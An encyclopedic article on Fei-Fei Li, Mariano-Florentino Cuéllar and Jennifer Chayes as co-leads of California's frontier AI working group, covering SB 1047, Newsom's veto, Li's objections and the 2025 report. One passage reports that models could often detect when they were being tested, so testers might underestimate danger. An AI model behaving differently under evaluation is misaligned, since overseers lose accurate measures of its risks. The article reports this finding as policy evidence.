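# Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes as co-leads of California's frontier AI working group

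## The veto, the appointment and the three institutions

Three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the Working Group), which advised the state on rules for the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom asked them to do so on 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The Working Group published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a successor to SB 1047. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 eight weeks before the veto, so her appointment raised the question of how far the co-leads' views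 would shape the state's next attempt to regulate these models.

Foundation models are general-purpose AI models that are expensive to train and on which many applications run. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Bommasani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025. Some developers keep their frontier models on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Part of the dispute over SB 1047 was about a developer's responsibility for copies it no longer holds.

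### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only above a threshold, meaning a number (such as training cost or computing power) above which a developer or model falls under a rule. It covered models that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered developers who trained a covered model further, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the numbers of operations by regulation, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

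The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not.

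Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut everything down promptly. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would turn the model off, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could have requested the full one.

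Critics called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch". The bill defined a shutdown as covering training runs and the models and copies under the developer's control, so the requirement did not extend to an open-weight model running on a stranger's machine. The duty of care was wider and put more responsibility on open-weight developers. It required developers to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives", a term that included copies, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of who controlled the copies.

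Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess it and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. This differs from third-party evaluation, in which people outside the company test the model itself. Developers would also have had to tell the attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours. This requirement was similar to, but narrower than, adverse event reporting, a system for telling a public authority about harm or near-harm after a product is in use. The Working Group's final report addressed both third-party evaluation and adverse event reporting.

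The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that the attorney general could hold developers liable if models they directly control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill's text is a little narrower. The attorney general could sue over a violation of the act, so harm alone would not have been enough. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million. Courts could also award damages and order a company to change its practices.

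The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. Developers could not stop employees, contractors or unpaid advisers on critical-harm risk from taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. They would have had to run an anonymous internal channel for such complaints. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations. The governor would have appointed five members, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

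### Newsom's reasons

Almost all of Newsom's objections in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) concern what the bill covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also argued that the bill ignored whether people use a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. Both objections reflect his doubt that a model's size is a good measure of its risk.

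His third reason was that any framework had to keep up with the technology, and he wrote that he would not settle for one without an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The bill partly addressed this, since it would have let the agency revise the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the threshold would still have been a measure of size, so revising it would not have met his deeper objection.

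Newsom agreed with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and for severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. In his veto message, he raised no specific objection to the shutdown requirement, the audits or the whistleblower protections. An adviser who read the message literally would have concluded that he disputed the threshold but left most of the bill's other provisions open for discussion.

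### The request and the group's standing

The California Governor's Office announced the appointment in a press release, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). The same package included 17 bills on generative AI (software that produces text, images and the like) that Newsom had signed in 30 days, and new state work on threats to critical infrastructure. The three experts were to help California "develop workable guardrails", with a focus on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. This meant both forecasting how fast the models would improve and what dangers would follow, and advising on policy. The press release included no method for the forecast and no list of questions for the policy advice.

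Ten weeks later, the co-leads added detail to the plan and set a timetable, which they met. In the *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), dated 11 December, they promised a draft with a review of recent research in the first quarter of 2025, then workshops and written comments, then a final report by summer for the governor and the legislature to consider.

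By the end, the balance between the two jobs had shifted toward policy. Bommasani and colleagues described the request as one for a report to help California with the "deployment, use, and governance" of generative AI, and they delivered mainly a set of policy principles. For the state of capabilities and risks, they built on an existing international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and added a survey of developments since the veto. They covered only frontier models, which they said was how the Working Group understood the governor's request. The co-leads evidently had considerable freedom to interpret that request.

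The Working Group could not write or approve regulations or block a bill, and Bommasani and colleagues stated that they argued neither for nor against any particular legislation. In the September press release, the December update and the opening pages of the final report, the governor's office and the co-leads traced the group to the governor's request and cited no statute, budget or rule on disclosing financial interests. The governor's office added in the press release that the project built on a partnership created after Newsom's 2023 executive order on generative AI. That order is the closest thing to a formal basis in the three documents. A disclosure rule may still have applied, since universities have their own conflict-of-interest policies. But the members of SB 1047's planned board would have faced an explicit ban on financial interests in the companies they regulated, and no comparable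 public rule for the Working Group has turned up. This difference is partly due to their roles, since the board would have held regulatory power and the Working Group only gave advice.

The co-leads also described the project as scholarly work by each of them that did "not represent the positions of their institutions", and the final report extends the disclaimer to every contributor. The separation between their work and their institutions had been less clear on the day of the appointment, when Chayes said her college "stands at the ready" to provide science and policy recommendations and Li said her institute looked forward to continuing its partnership with the state.

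### Why Stanford and Berkeley were at hand

That partnership was a year old. Newsom had signed Executive Order N-12-23 on 6 September 2023, mostly to govern how state agencies buy, test and use generative AI. The sixth item of the State of California's *Executive order* (2023) directed the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development to pursue a formal partnership with Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). The partners were to evaluate the effects of generative AI on California, consider what the state should do "to advance its leadership in this industry", and hold a joint summit in 2024. The arrangement thus included economic promotion as well as the study of risk from the start.

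The summit was held in San Francisco on 29 May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature. According to *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024), from the California Governor's Office, the two academic bodies hosted it with two state agencies, and the panels covered work, climate and infrastructure. Chayes spoke of a measured approach that "incentivizes innovation while ensuring safety", and Li called for more investment in the public sector. Stanford HAI's page *Joint California Summit on Generative AI* lists both near the top of the speakers, directly after Newsom.

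When Newsom needed advisers four months later, two of the three were already working with his office, so their views on SB 1047 aren't needed to explain their selection. Cuéllar's selection is harder to explain this way, because the executive order does not name the Carnegie Endowment and he is not on the summit's speaker list. The press release first described him as a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on the social and ethical implications of computing research, and gave his Carnegie post only beneath his statement.

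### The three co-leads

In 2024, Li was co-director of Stanford HAI and on leave from her computer science professorship. She founded the institute in 2019 with the former Stanford provost John Etchemendy and the computer scientists Christopher Manning and James Landay, according to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026). The institute funds research across the university, runs a boot camp on AI for policymakers in Congress and publishes the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Since 2021 it has also housed a center for research on foundation models, a subject close to that of the governor's request.

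Li's scientific reputation rests on ImageNet, a large database of labeled pictures, and on the contest in which researchers used it to compare image-recognition programs. Both helped to start the current era of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Stanford HAI's profile *Fei-Fei Li* records that she directed Stanford's AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018 and spent a sabbatical, from January 2017 to September 2018, as a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at its cloud business. The Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li* notes that she later sat on a federal task force on a national AI research resource. By 2024 she was also running a start-up, World Labs. In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with its data science program, with Landay as sole director. Stanford HAI's *About* page in late November 2026 lists Li as founding director, co-chair of the advisory council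 and special adviser on AI to Stanford's president.

Cuéllar, the only lawyer of the three, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which Andrew Carnegie created in 1910. The endowment researches international cooperation, conflict and governance and advises policymakers. Stanford Law School's *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar* lists a Stanford professorship, service as a justice of the Supreme Court of California, and work in the White House and federal agencies under three presidents. His scholarship covered administrative law, which governs how public agencies make and enforce rules. The group was advising on regulation, and his experience filled a gap that two scientists would have left.

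Of the three co-leads, Cuéllar has changed positions the most since the final report. He left Carnegie in July 2026, and on 4 August the AI developer Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions*, 2026). Anthropic said he had been a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, since January 2026 and had resigned that seat to take the job. He is still a professor at Stanford Law School. His first Anthropic post began about seven months after the final report came out.

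Chayes was and still is dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. It became a college only in July 2023. According to UC Berkeley's job notice *Assistant Dean of Students*, it had more than 4,500 undergraduates and the two largest majors on campus, computer science and data science. Chayes began as a mathematician and taught at UCLA. She joined Microsoft Research in 1997 and co-founded its Theory Group, according to a Georgia Tech biography. CITRIS, a University of California research center, says in *Jennifer Chayes* that she went on to found and run three of the company's laboratories, in New England, New York and Montreal.

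Chayes's research is on phase transitions (abrupt changes in the behavior of a large system when some quantity passes a critical value) and the structure of networks. Microsoft credits her as a co-inventor of graphons, mathematical objects that describe the shape a network approaches as it grows very large. More than two decades in an industrial laboratory gave her a close view of how a technology company does research, though none of this is policy work. She signed the *2026 Annual Report* of UC Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society as dean, which makes her the only co-lead who still holds the same post as when Newsom appointed them.

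## What the three had said about governing AI by September 2024

Of the three co-leads, only Li seems to have taken a public position on SB 1047. She criticized the bill in *Fortune* on 6 August 2024, in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*. No public statement for or against the bill by Cuéllar or Chayes has turned up.

Li called the bill "well-meaning" but expected it to hurt groups already at a disadvantage to the large technology companies: the public sector, universities and small firms. She objected to its liability rules, shutdown requirement, threshold and likely effect on academic research, and to its lack of provisions on bias and deepfakes. She ended by offering to help write a better bill.

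Wiener was still amending the bill when Li published. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists a version dated 3 July and no other until 19 August, so the July text was current at that point. Two documents give a good idea of its contents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, with the proposed bill text attached. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* is a list of Wiener's mid-August changes by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. It often gives the old rule beside the new one, which is good evidence of what the July text said. Where only the June text covers a point, the July wording could have been different.

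Two well-known AI researchers answered Li. Gary Marcus went through her claims in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, and asked her to reconsider. Yoshua Bengio (2024) replied in *Fortune* nine days after her article with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. The magazine noted that Wiener's office had facilitated Bengio's piece.

### Liability for other people's misuse

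Li wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both "the party responsible and the original developer" liable. She argued that no developer could predict every use, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs", and that fear of liability would make developers act defensively.

This description of the bill was too broad. The developer's duty covered only critical harms, and the attorney general could sue only over a violation of the act. Marcus similarly argued that developers had only to put "reasonable safeguards" in place against a short list of disasters, not predict every use. The $100 million threshold also excluded budding coders.

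Li's concern about copies that other people modify was better supported, and the Assembly committee shared it. The June text required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" about their models and derivatives, including copies that strangers had fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model just over the threshold, that is almost a third of the computing power used in the original training. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that developers could guarantee a model's safety across that range.

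The committee's reason was that fine-tuning can change a model with very little data. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). It compared this with OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which it put at roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, an outsider could begin to alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much text as was used to train it.

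The bill was harsher in one respect in early August than Li described. Judging by Calvin's list, the attorney general could then seek civil penalties for a violation that had harmed nobody. The August amendments limited those penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, and made developers liable only for harm their model had caused or "materially enabled". The original developer would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

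The amendments also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Under the June text, a state body could have reset the fine-tuning threshold from 2027 with no minimum cost. It had to follow scientific evidence and international standards, but it could in principle have brought in small firms that adapt other companies' models. The new minimum prevented this because no agency could change it. Its immediate effect would have been small, because at a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations already cost $30 million. It would have mattered more as computing became cheaper.

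The drafters seem to have made a mistake when they added the $10 million minimum. The California Legislature's final text also put it into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, that definition covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap modifications that had worried the committee. Developers would still have had to assess the risks of later modification in their safety protocols, so the mistake might have made little difference in practice.

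Even so, Li's complaint still applied in a narrower form. A developer who failed to take reasonable care could still have been liable for a catastrophe that someone else caused with the model. The final text would also have voided any contract that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access. Bengio considered such a burden normal, since makers of cars, electrical appliances and medicines all have to meet safety rules. He and Li disagreed about whether AI developers should be treated like other manufacturers, and the bill's wording could not resolve that disagreement.

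### The shutdown requirement and open-source work

Li wrote that every model above the threshold would have to include a "kill switch". She argued that developers would be reluctant to build on programs they had downloaded if they feared that someone would delete them, and that this would "devastate the open-source community".

Of all Li's claims, this one matches the bill's text least well. Under the June text, a developer had to be able to stop the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the developer did not have to be able to shut down a copy running on a stranger's computer. The Assembly committee told open-source developers that the models they downloaded would "not contain an immutable kill switch". It added that a company could build the shutdown capability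 into its hardware rather than into the model. Marcus and Bengio both corrected Li on this point, and Bengio added that the exception was there to let open-source developers comply.

Her reading had some basis in the drafting. In the June text, "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, while "a covered model" had no such limit. By the end of August, the legislature had applied the limit to both. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the exclusions in an earlier version were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The June text also let a court order a violator to delete a model and its trained parameters. According to Calvin, the August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies.

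One shutdown requirement in the California Legislature's final text applied to companies other than the developer. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model. Very few university groups or volunteer programmers use that much.

The duty of care provides the stronger argument for Li's concern about open-source work. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, so they would have had to be satisfied before release that strangers could not easily use it to cause a catastrophe. Bengio accepted this, writing that compliance for open models much more advanced than those of 2024 would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could undo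 the release.

Bengio said he had supported open source all his life but did not consider it good in all circumstances. He wanted a democratic process to decide when the risks outweighed the benefits. Li said that AI policy "must empower open-source development". As she feared, the bill would have made it harder to release the most capable open models, though through the duty of care rather than a kill switch.

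### Academic research and the threshold

Li's prediction that the bill would be "a death knell to academic AI" depended on the same effect. She acknowledged that universities' own models fell below the threshold, but argued that computer science students learn by studying open-weight models and that universities, which already have far less data and computing power than large companies, would suffer if companies stopped sharing.

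The harm would therefore have been indirect and delayed. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the computing power that would bring a model under the bill, so the open models students were then using would not have been covered. The risk was that companies would withhold the next generation. Meta had released its open model Llama 3 in April 2024 and counted 20 million downloads by August. Its state policy manager said the company was worried about "open source innovation", according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). That is weak evidence for Li's prediction, since Meta had an interest in the outcome and the newspaper reported no plan to stop releasing models.

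Li also called for more public investment in AI but did not mention that the bill provided for some. The bill included CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power they could not afford. Calvin lists the cluster's move to the University of California among the August changes. However, the bill's final text required only a plan for the cluster, and only if a later budget paid for it.

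Russell Wald, deputy director of Li's institute, Stanford HAI, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he still opposed the bill after the August amendments, which he called "more about optics than substance". He said they did little for academic institutions and open-source communities, the groups Li had written about. Wald was speaking for himself, and his statement does not show what Li thought of the amended bill.

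Li called the threshold "arbitrary" and described it as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million, but the bill required both for a newly trained model. She warned that universities would reach the threshold if governments invested more in public research, but a university would have had to spend more than $100 million training a single model. Marcus and Bengio stressed that the cost threshold excluded small companies, and Marcus said that firms able to spend that much were "not exactly 'little-tech'".

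Neither reply addressed whether computing power is a good measure of danger, and Li had a better case on this point. The Assembly committee itself was unsure where the threshold should be. It thought a model well below it, such as GPT-4, could cause a critical harm, though this was unlikely, and that models above it might prove harmless. It also noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold ten times lower. The committee's answer was to make the threshold revisable.

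Newsom later shared Li's doubts about regulating models by size, but he worried that the bill's threshold would miss dangerous small models, while Li feared it would eventually catch harmless academic work. Lowering the threshold would have eased his concern and worsened hers, so agreeing that the bill used a poor measure did not mean they agreed on a better one.

### Bias, deepfakes and Li's alternative

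Li was most alarmed that the bill did not address "the potential harms of AI advancement, including bias and deepfakes". She was right, since its definition of critical harm covered neither. But SB 1047 was one of roughly 50 AI bills before the legislature, the *Los Angeles Times* reported, and others dealt with more immediate harms. Several bills on the list that the California Governor's Office published on the day of the veto concern deepfakes. One requires large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and another makes it a crime to distribute realistic fake sexual images that cause serious distress. None of the summaries on that list mentions bias, so Li's complaint about bias applied to the wider package as well.

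Li's own proposals were general. She wanted policy to support open-source development, set "uniform and well-reasoned rules" and build consumer confidence. She had also urged President Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality", meaning a large national push in AI education, research and development. Bengio agreed about the moonshot. He said that he, like Li, would prefer federal safety rules, but he thought the deadlock in Congress made state action indispensable. His description of Li's view went slightly beyond her article, in which she asked for uniform rules and warned of effects across the country but did not say that California should leave the matter to Congress.

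Marcus objected that Li had made no concrete suggestion for preventing mass casualties, large cyberattacks or serious crimes committed by AI systems acting on their own. The objection is fair. Li wrote "I am not anti-AI governance" and called legislation critical to the safe advancement of AI, but she did not specify in her article what a bill on catastrophic risk should require.

Li's article defended open-source and academic work and questioned the bill's threshold, but she raised no objection to written safety protocols, testing before release, outside audits, incident reports or protection for whistleblowers. As a co-lead, she could therefore support most of the bill's other methods of oversight without contradicting her article. Her offer to work with Wiener suggests that she expected some law to follow.

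### Cuéllar, Chayes and the appointment-day statements

Cuéllar had written about AI as a legal scholar before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His publications include a 2019 article in the *Columbia Law Review* on AI and the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, and *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report he co-wrote on federal agencies' use of AI. With Larsen, Lee and Webb, he also ran a randomized survey experiment on whether information about AI regulation changes what managers intend to do. This work shows a long interest in how legal institutions handle AI, but it came too early to show what he thought of the bill. Chayes called for a "measured approach" at the state's summit in May 2024, which is too general to show whether she supported or opposed the bill.

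On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office published a short statement from each of them. Cuéllar wrote that frontier AI brought "enormous benefits as well as real risks that require sustained, careful judgment", and that he looked forward to helping California "get the balance right". Chayes called it critical to "nurture a robust innovation economy and foster academic research". She presented this as the way to spread AI's benefits while protecting people from "bad actors and grave harms". Li wrote that governing AI required "scientific evidence to determine how to best foster innovation and mitigate risk".

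All three paired benefits with risks, as one would expect in a governor's press release. Li's appeal to evidence was close to Newsom's request for an empirical analysis. Only Chayes mentioned academic research, which had been a main theme of Li's August article. Chayes's phrase "grave harms" also came closest to the catastrophes that SB 1047 had targeted. Cuéllar was the only one who did not mention innovation. None of them referred to SB 1047, liability, thresholds or open-weight models, and Li did not repeat her specific objections to the bill.

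## What observers expected, and what the report said

### How opponents used Li's article

Li's article became part of the campaign against SB 1047. On 9 August 2024, three days after the article appeared, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), published a news item quoting her on the shutdown requirement and on students' access to models. The headline listed "tech experts" alongside the chamber and a "leading Calif. Democrat", Representative Zoe Lofgren.

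Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written to Wiener on 7 August, the day after Li's article. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. They argued that methods for measuring AI risks were "still in their infancy", that the bill neglected proven harms such as deepfakes, and that it would hurt open-source software, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Li had also made the last two points.

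Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, joined them and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, wrote that Pelosi and her colleagues "side with" Li, but their agreement doesn't show how much Li's article influenced them. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued their case without citing Li in a follow-up letter to the speaker of the state Assembly on 19 August, and credited their conclusions largely to the science committee's own staff. They also said they would support the bill's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster, and they welcomed its new public reporting requirements.

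### Reactions to the appointment

News reports of the veto focused on Li. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described a task force "led by" her, then noted that her start-up had raised $230 million and that she was a vocal opponent of the bill. KQED also noted her opposition, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* named her but neither of her co-leads. None of these reporters predicted that Li would weaken the state's next rules, but they presented the facts together, and readers could draw that conclusion.

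Most critics attacked the veto and said little about the advisers. The nonprofit Accountable Tech called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies", Axios reported. The Los Angeles Times wrote in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) that the veto added to criticism that Newsom sided too often with companies such as Meta and Google. In its editorial *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, Transformer accused Li of falsely arguing that the shutdown requirement would devastate open source, but did not mention her new role.

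The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz connected Li's role to future policy on his blog, thezvi. He noted that Newsom was "centrally consulting" Li and had complained that the bill ignored how people use AI systems. From this he inferred that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz "did get to Newsom in the end", and he predicted rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the models themselves. He thought this was the worst available option because anyone can use a capable model for almost any purpose once it is out. In his view, limits on use would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, while companies deploying AI for ordinary purposes would face a growing list of duties.

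The inference about Andreessen Horowitz is weak to the extent that it relies on Li. The firm had a more direct route to the governor through Jason Kinney, a lobbyist it had hired and whom Transformer described as a Newsom confidant. The prediction about use-based rules is more useful because readers can check it against the final report and SB 53.

Opponents of SB 1047 welcomed Newsom's veto. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked him for choosing economic growth over "safetyism". Google said it looked forward to working with the governor's "responsible AI initiative". OpenAI offered to work with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, a list that left out the catastrophic risks the bill had addressed. These statements are good evidence that the companies liked the veto, but much weaker evidence of what they expected from the three academics.

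Wiener was angry with Newsom but did not criticize the co-leads. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support "patently absurd" and complained that the governor's office had not raised its objections while he could still amend the text. He also said he looked forward to engaging with the working group the following year. He had a practical reason to be civil, since any new bill would need the signature of the governor who had appointed the co-leads.

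### Li's company and the question of disclosure

Li, a co-lead of the Working Group, also co-founded and ran World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional space. Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures led the company's initial funding of $230 million, according to *Fortune*'s profile of Li. Transformer described Andreessen Horowitz as the leader of the campaign against SB 1047.

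World Labs probably had little at stake in the bill at the time, since training a single model above the $100 million threshold would have used over two-fifths of what it had raised in that round. Its investor had a wider interest in how California regulated AI. But Li's published objections were mostly about universities and open-source developers, and she had professional reasons to care about both. Her academic views and her investor's interests both gave her reason to oppose SB 1047, so it is impossible to tell from her opposition alone which mattered more.

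No known rule required the co-leads to disclose financial interests, and they disclosed none in the working group's December update or final report. The report's credits list only Stanford as Li's affiliation, and the governor's office also left out World Labs when it described her in June 2025. Newspapers had written about the company on the day of the veto, but a reader would not learn of it from the report.

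That omission fits poorly with the report's own advice. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know whether a developer pays the outsiders who test its models, and they valued independent testers for their "lack of commercial and contractual entanglement". Policy advice differs from a safety test, but disclosure is useful for much the same reason, since readers can better judge an expert's conclusions if they know who funds the expert's company.

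The report's text gives only limited support to the idea that the co-leads protected start-ups. Bommasani and colleagues warned against burdens that unfairly favor established companies, and said an exemption for small businesses could suit a law meant to encourage start-ups. But they advised against general thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build an influential and risky model, and they gave DeepSeek as an example. A size-based exemption would have been the simplest way to help a young company like World Labs.

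### The final report beside Li's article

The table sets the main points of Li's article against the final report.

| Subject | Li, August 2024 | Final report, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Called the bill's threshold arbitrary | Training compute should not be used alone |
| Developers' liability for misuse | Opposed the bill's rules | No recommendation |
| Shutdown requirement | Opposed | No recommendation |
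| Open-weight models | Wanted policy to support them | Benefits and risks discussed; governance outside the scope |
| Public money for research | Wanted more | Outside the scope |
| Third-party evaluation | Raised no objection | Legal protection for outside testers |
| Whistleblowers | Raised no objection | Clear protection |
| Adverse event reporting | Raised no objection | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users |

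The closest agreement is on thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues sorted possible thresholds by whether they measure the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of making the model, the model's abilities, or its impact (such as its number of users). They objected to relying on training compute (the computing power used to train a model) because different types of model need very different amounts and better methods quickly make any fixed number out of date. Training compute is also a poor guide to how widely people will use a model. By early 2025, developers were also putting more computing power into running models, which training compute doesn't include.

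Both parts of SB 1047's threshold measured the resources used in training, so the bill went against this advice. Li had called the threshold arbitrary without much argument, and the report gave reasons. The report still suggested training compute as a first filter for finding developers that might need closer attention, because developers can estimate it before they start and outsiders may be able to check it. Test results exist only after the developer has built the model, and user numbers only after release, so neither can trigger duties that begin before training, as SB 1047's would have. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted regulators to be able to replace the measure itself, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change only the number of operations.

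Newsom had criticized the bill's threshold in his veto message before the Working Group existed. The report's position on thresholds could have come from him, from Li or from the research literature, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone.

The report differed more from the bill's opponents on harms that nobody has yet observed. Lofgren and Eshoo had complained that SB 1047 focused on "speculative misuse". Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence for policy includes predictions and simulations. They said, for example, that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great harm. They also cited oil companies, whose internal models from the 1960s to the 1980s predicted global warming while the companies stressed uncertainty in public.

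The report added new evidence about AI. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and models could often detect when someone was testing them, which might lead testers to underestimate the danger. The report advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond existing technology such as search engines. SB 1047's exception for readily available information was a narrower version of the same idea.

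Li's article did not rule out acting on such risks. She complained that the bill left out bias and deepfakes. The final report listed bias and fake intimate images among the harms with clear evidence, but made no specific proposals for either.

The report kept several of SB 1047's oversight aims but often changed the method. The bill would have required a yearly outside audit. The report concentrated on independent researchers, whom AI companies can threaten with account bans or legal action under their terms of service, and recommended a "safe harbor" to protect them. This would help university researchers, which fits Li's concern for academic work, although she had not asked for it in her article.

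The report suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report conduct that breaks a company's safety policy but not the law. It left open whether to cover contractors, whom SB 1047 would have protected. For adverse-event reporting, it favored starting with a narrow list of harms and expanding it with experience, so that many minor reports would not hide the important ones. Users could report too, whereas SB 1047 would have put the duty on developers. Unlike the bill, the report set no deadline or penalty.

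None of the report's eight principles addresses Li's two main objections, to liability and the shutdown requirement. Bommasani and colleagues did, however, argue that courts fill the gap when legislators do nothing, and that companies with published and independently checked safety practices might face fewer lawsuits. They did not say whether a developer should pay when someone else misuses its model. They took no side on any bill, so this omission doesn't show whether they supported or opposed SB 1047's liability rules.

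The report also left out much of what Li had wanted the state to do. Some commenters on the draft asked for public research funding or discussed the governance of open models, and the final report listed both subjects as outside its scope. A short passage on openness said that open-weight models benefit science and competition but may be easier to misuse. A footnote added that rules must deal with modified copies, the problem behind Li's strongest argument. The report did not, however, offer the support for open-source development that she had called for. These subjects would have been obvious places to start if she had tried to turn her article into state policy, though the Working Group chose its own scope and the co-leads may have put them aside to finish on time.

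Mowshowitz's prediction was mostly wrong. The report's main proposals concern the companies that build frontier models, and it treated calls for rules on particular uses as out of scope. The one exception is that a threshold based on impact could depend partly on whether people rely on a model for decisions about jobs or housing.

### How the reports were received

People on both sides of the SB 1047 dispute praised the draft. According to CalMatters, Wiener said that it struck "a thoughtful balance" and that his office was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, liked its attention to existing laws, which could help the state avoid duplicate rules.

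Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, said the draft was progress but wanted it to name specific duties and regulations. Koji Flynn-Do, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, welcomed its attention to safety protocols and testing and said there was "something for people on both sides". This was partly because the draft was so general that people who disagreed about the terms of a law could still approve of its principles.

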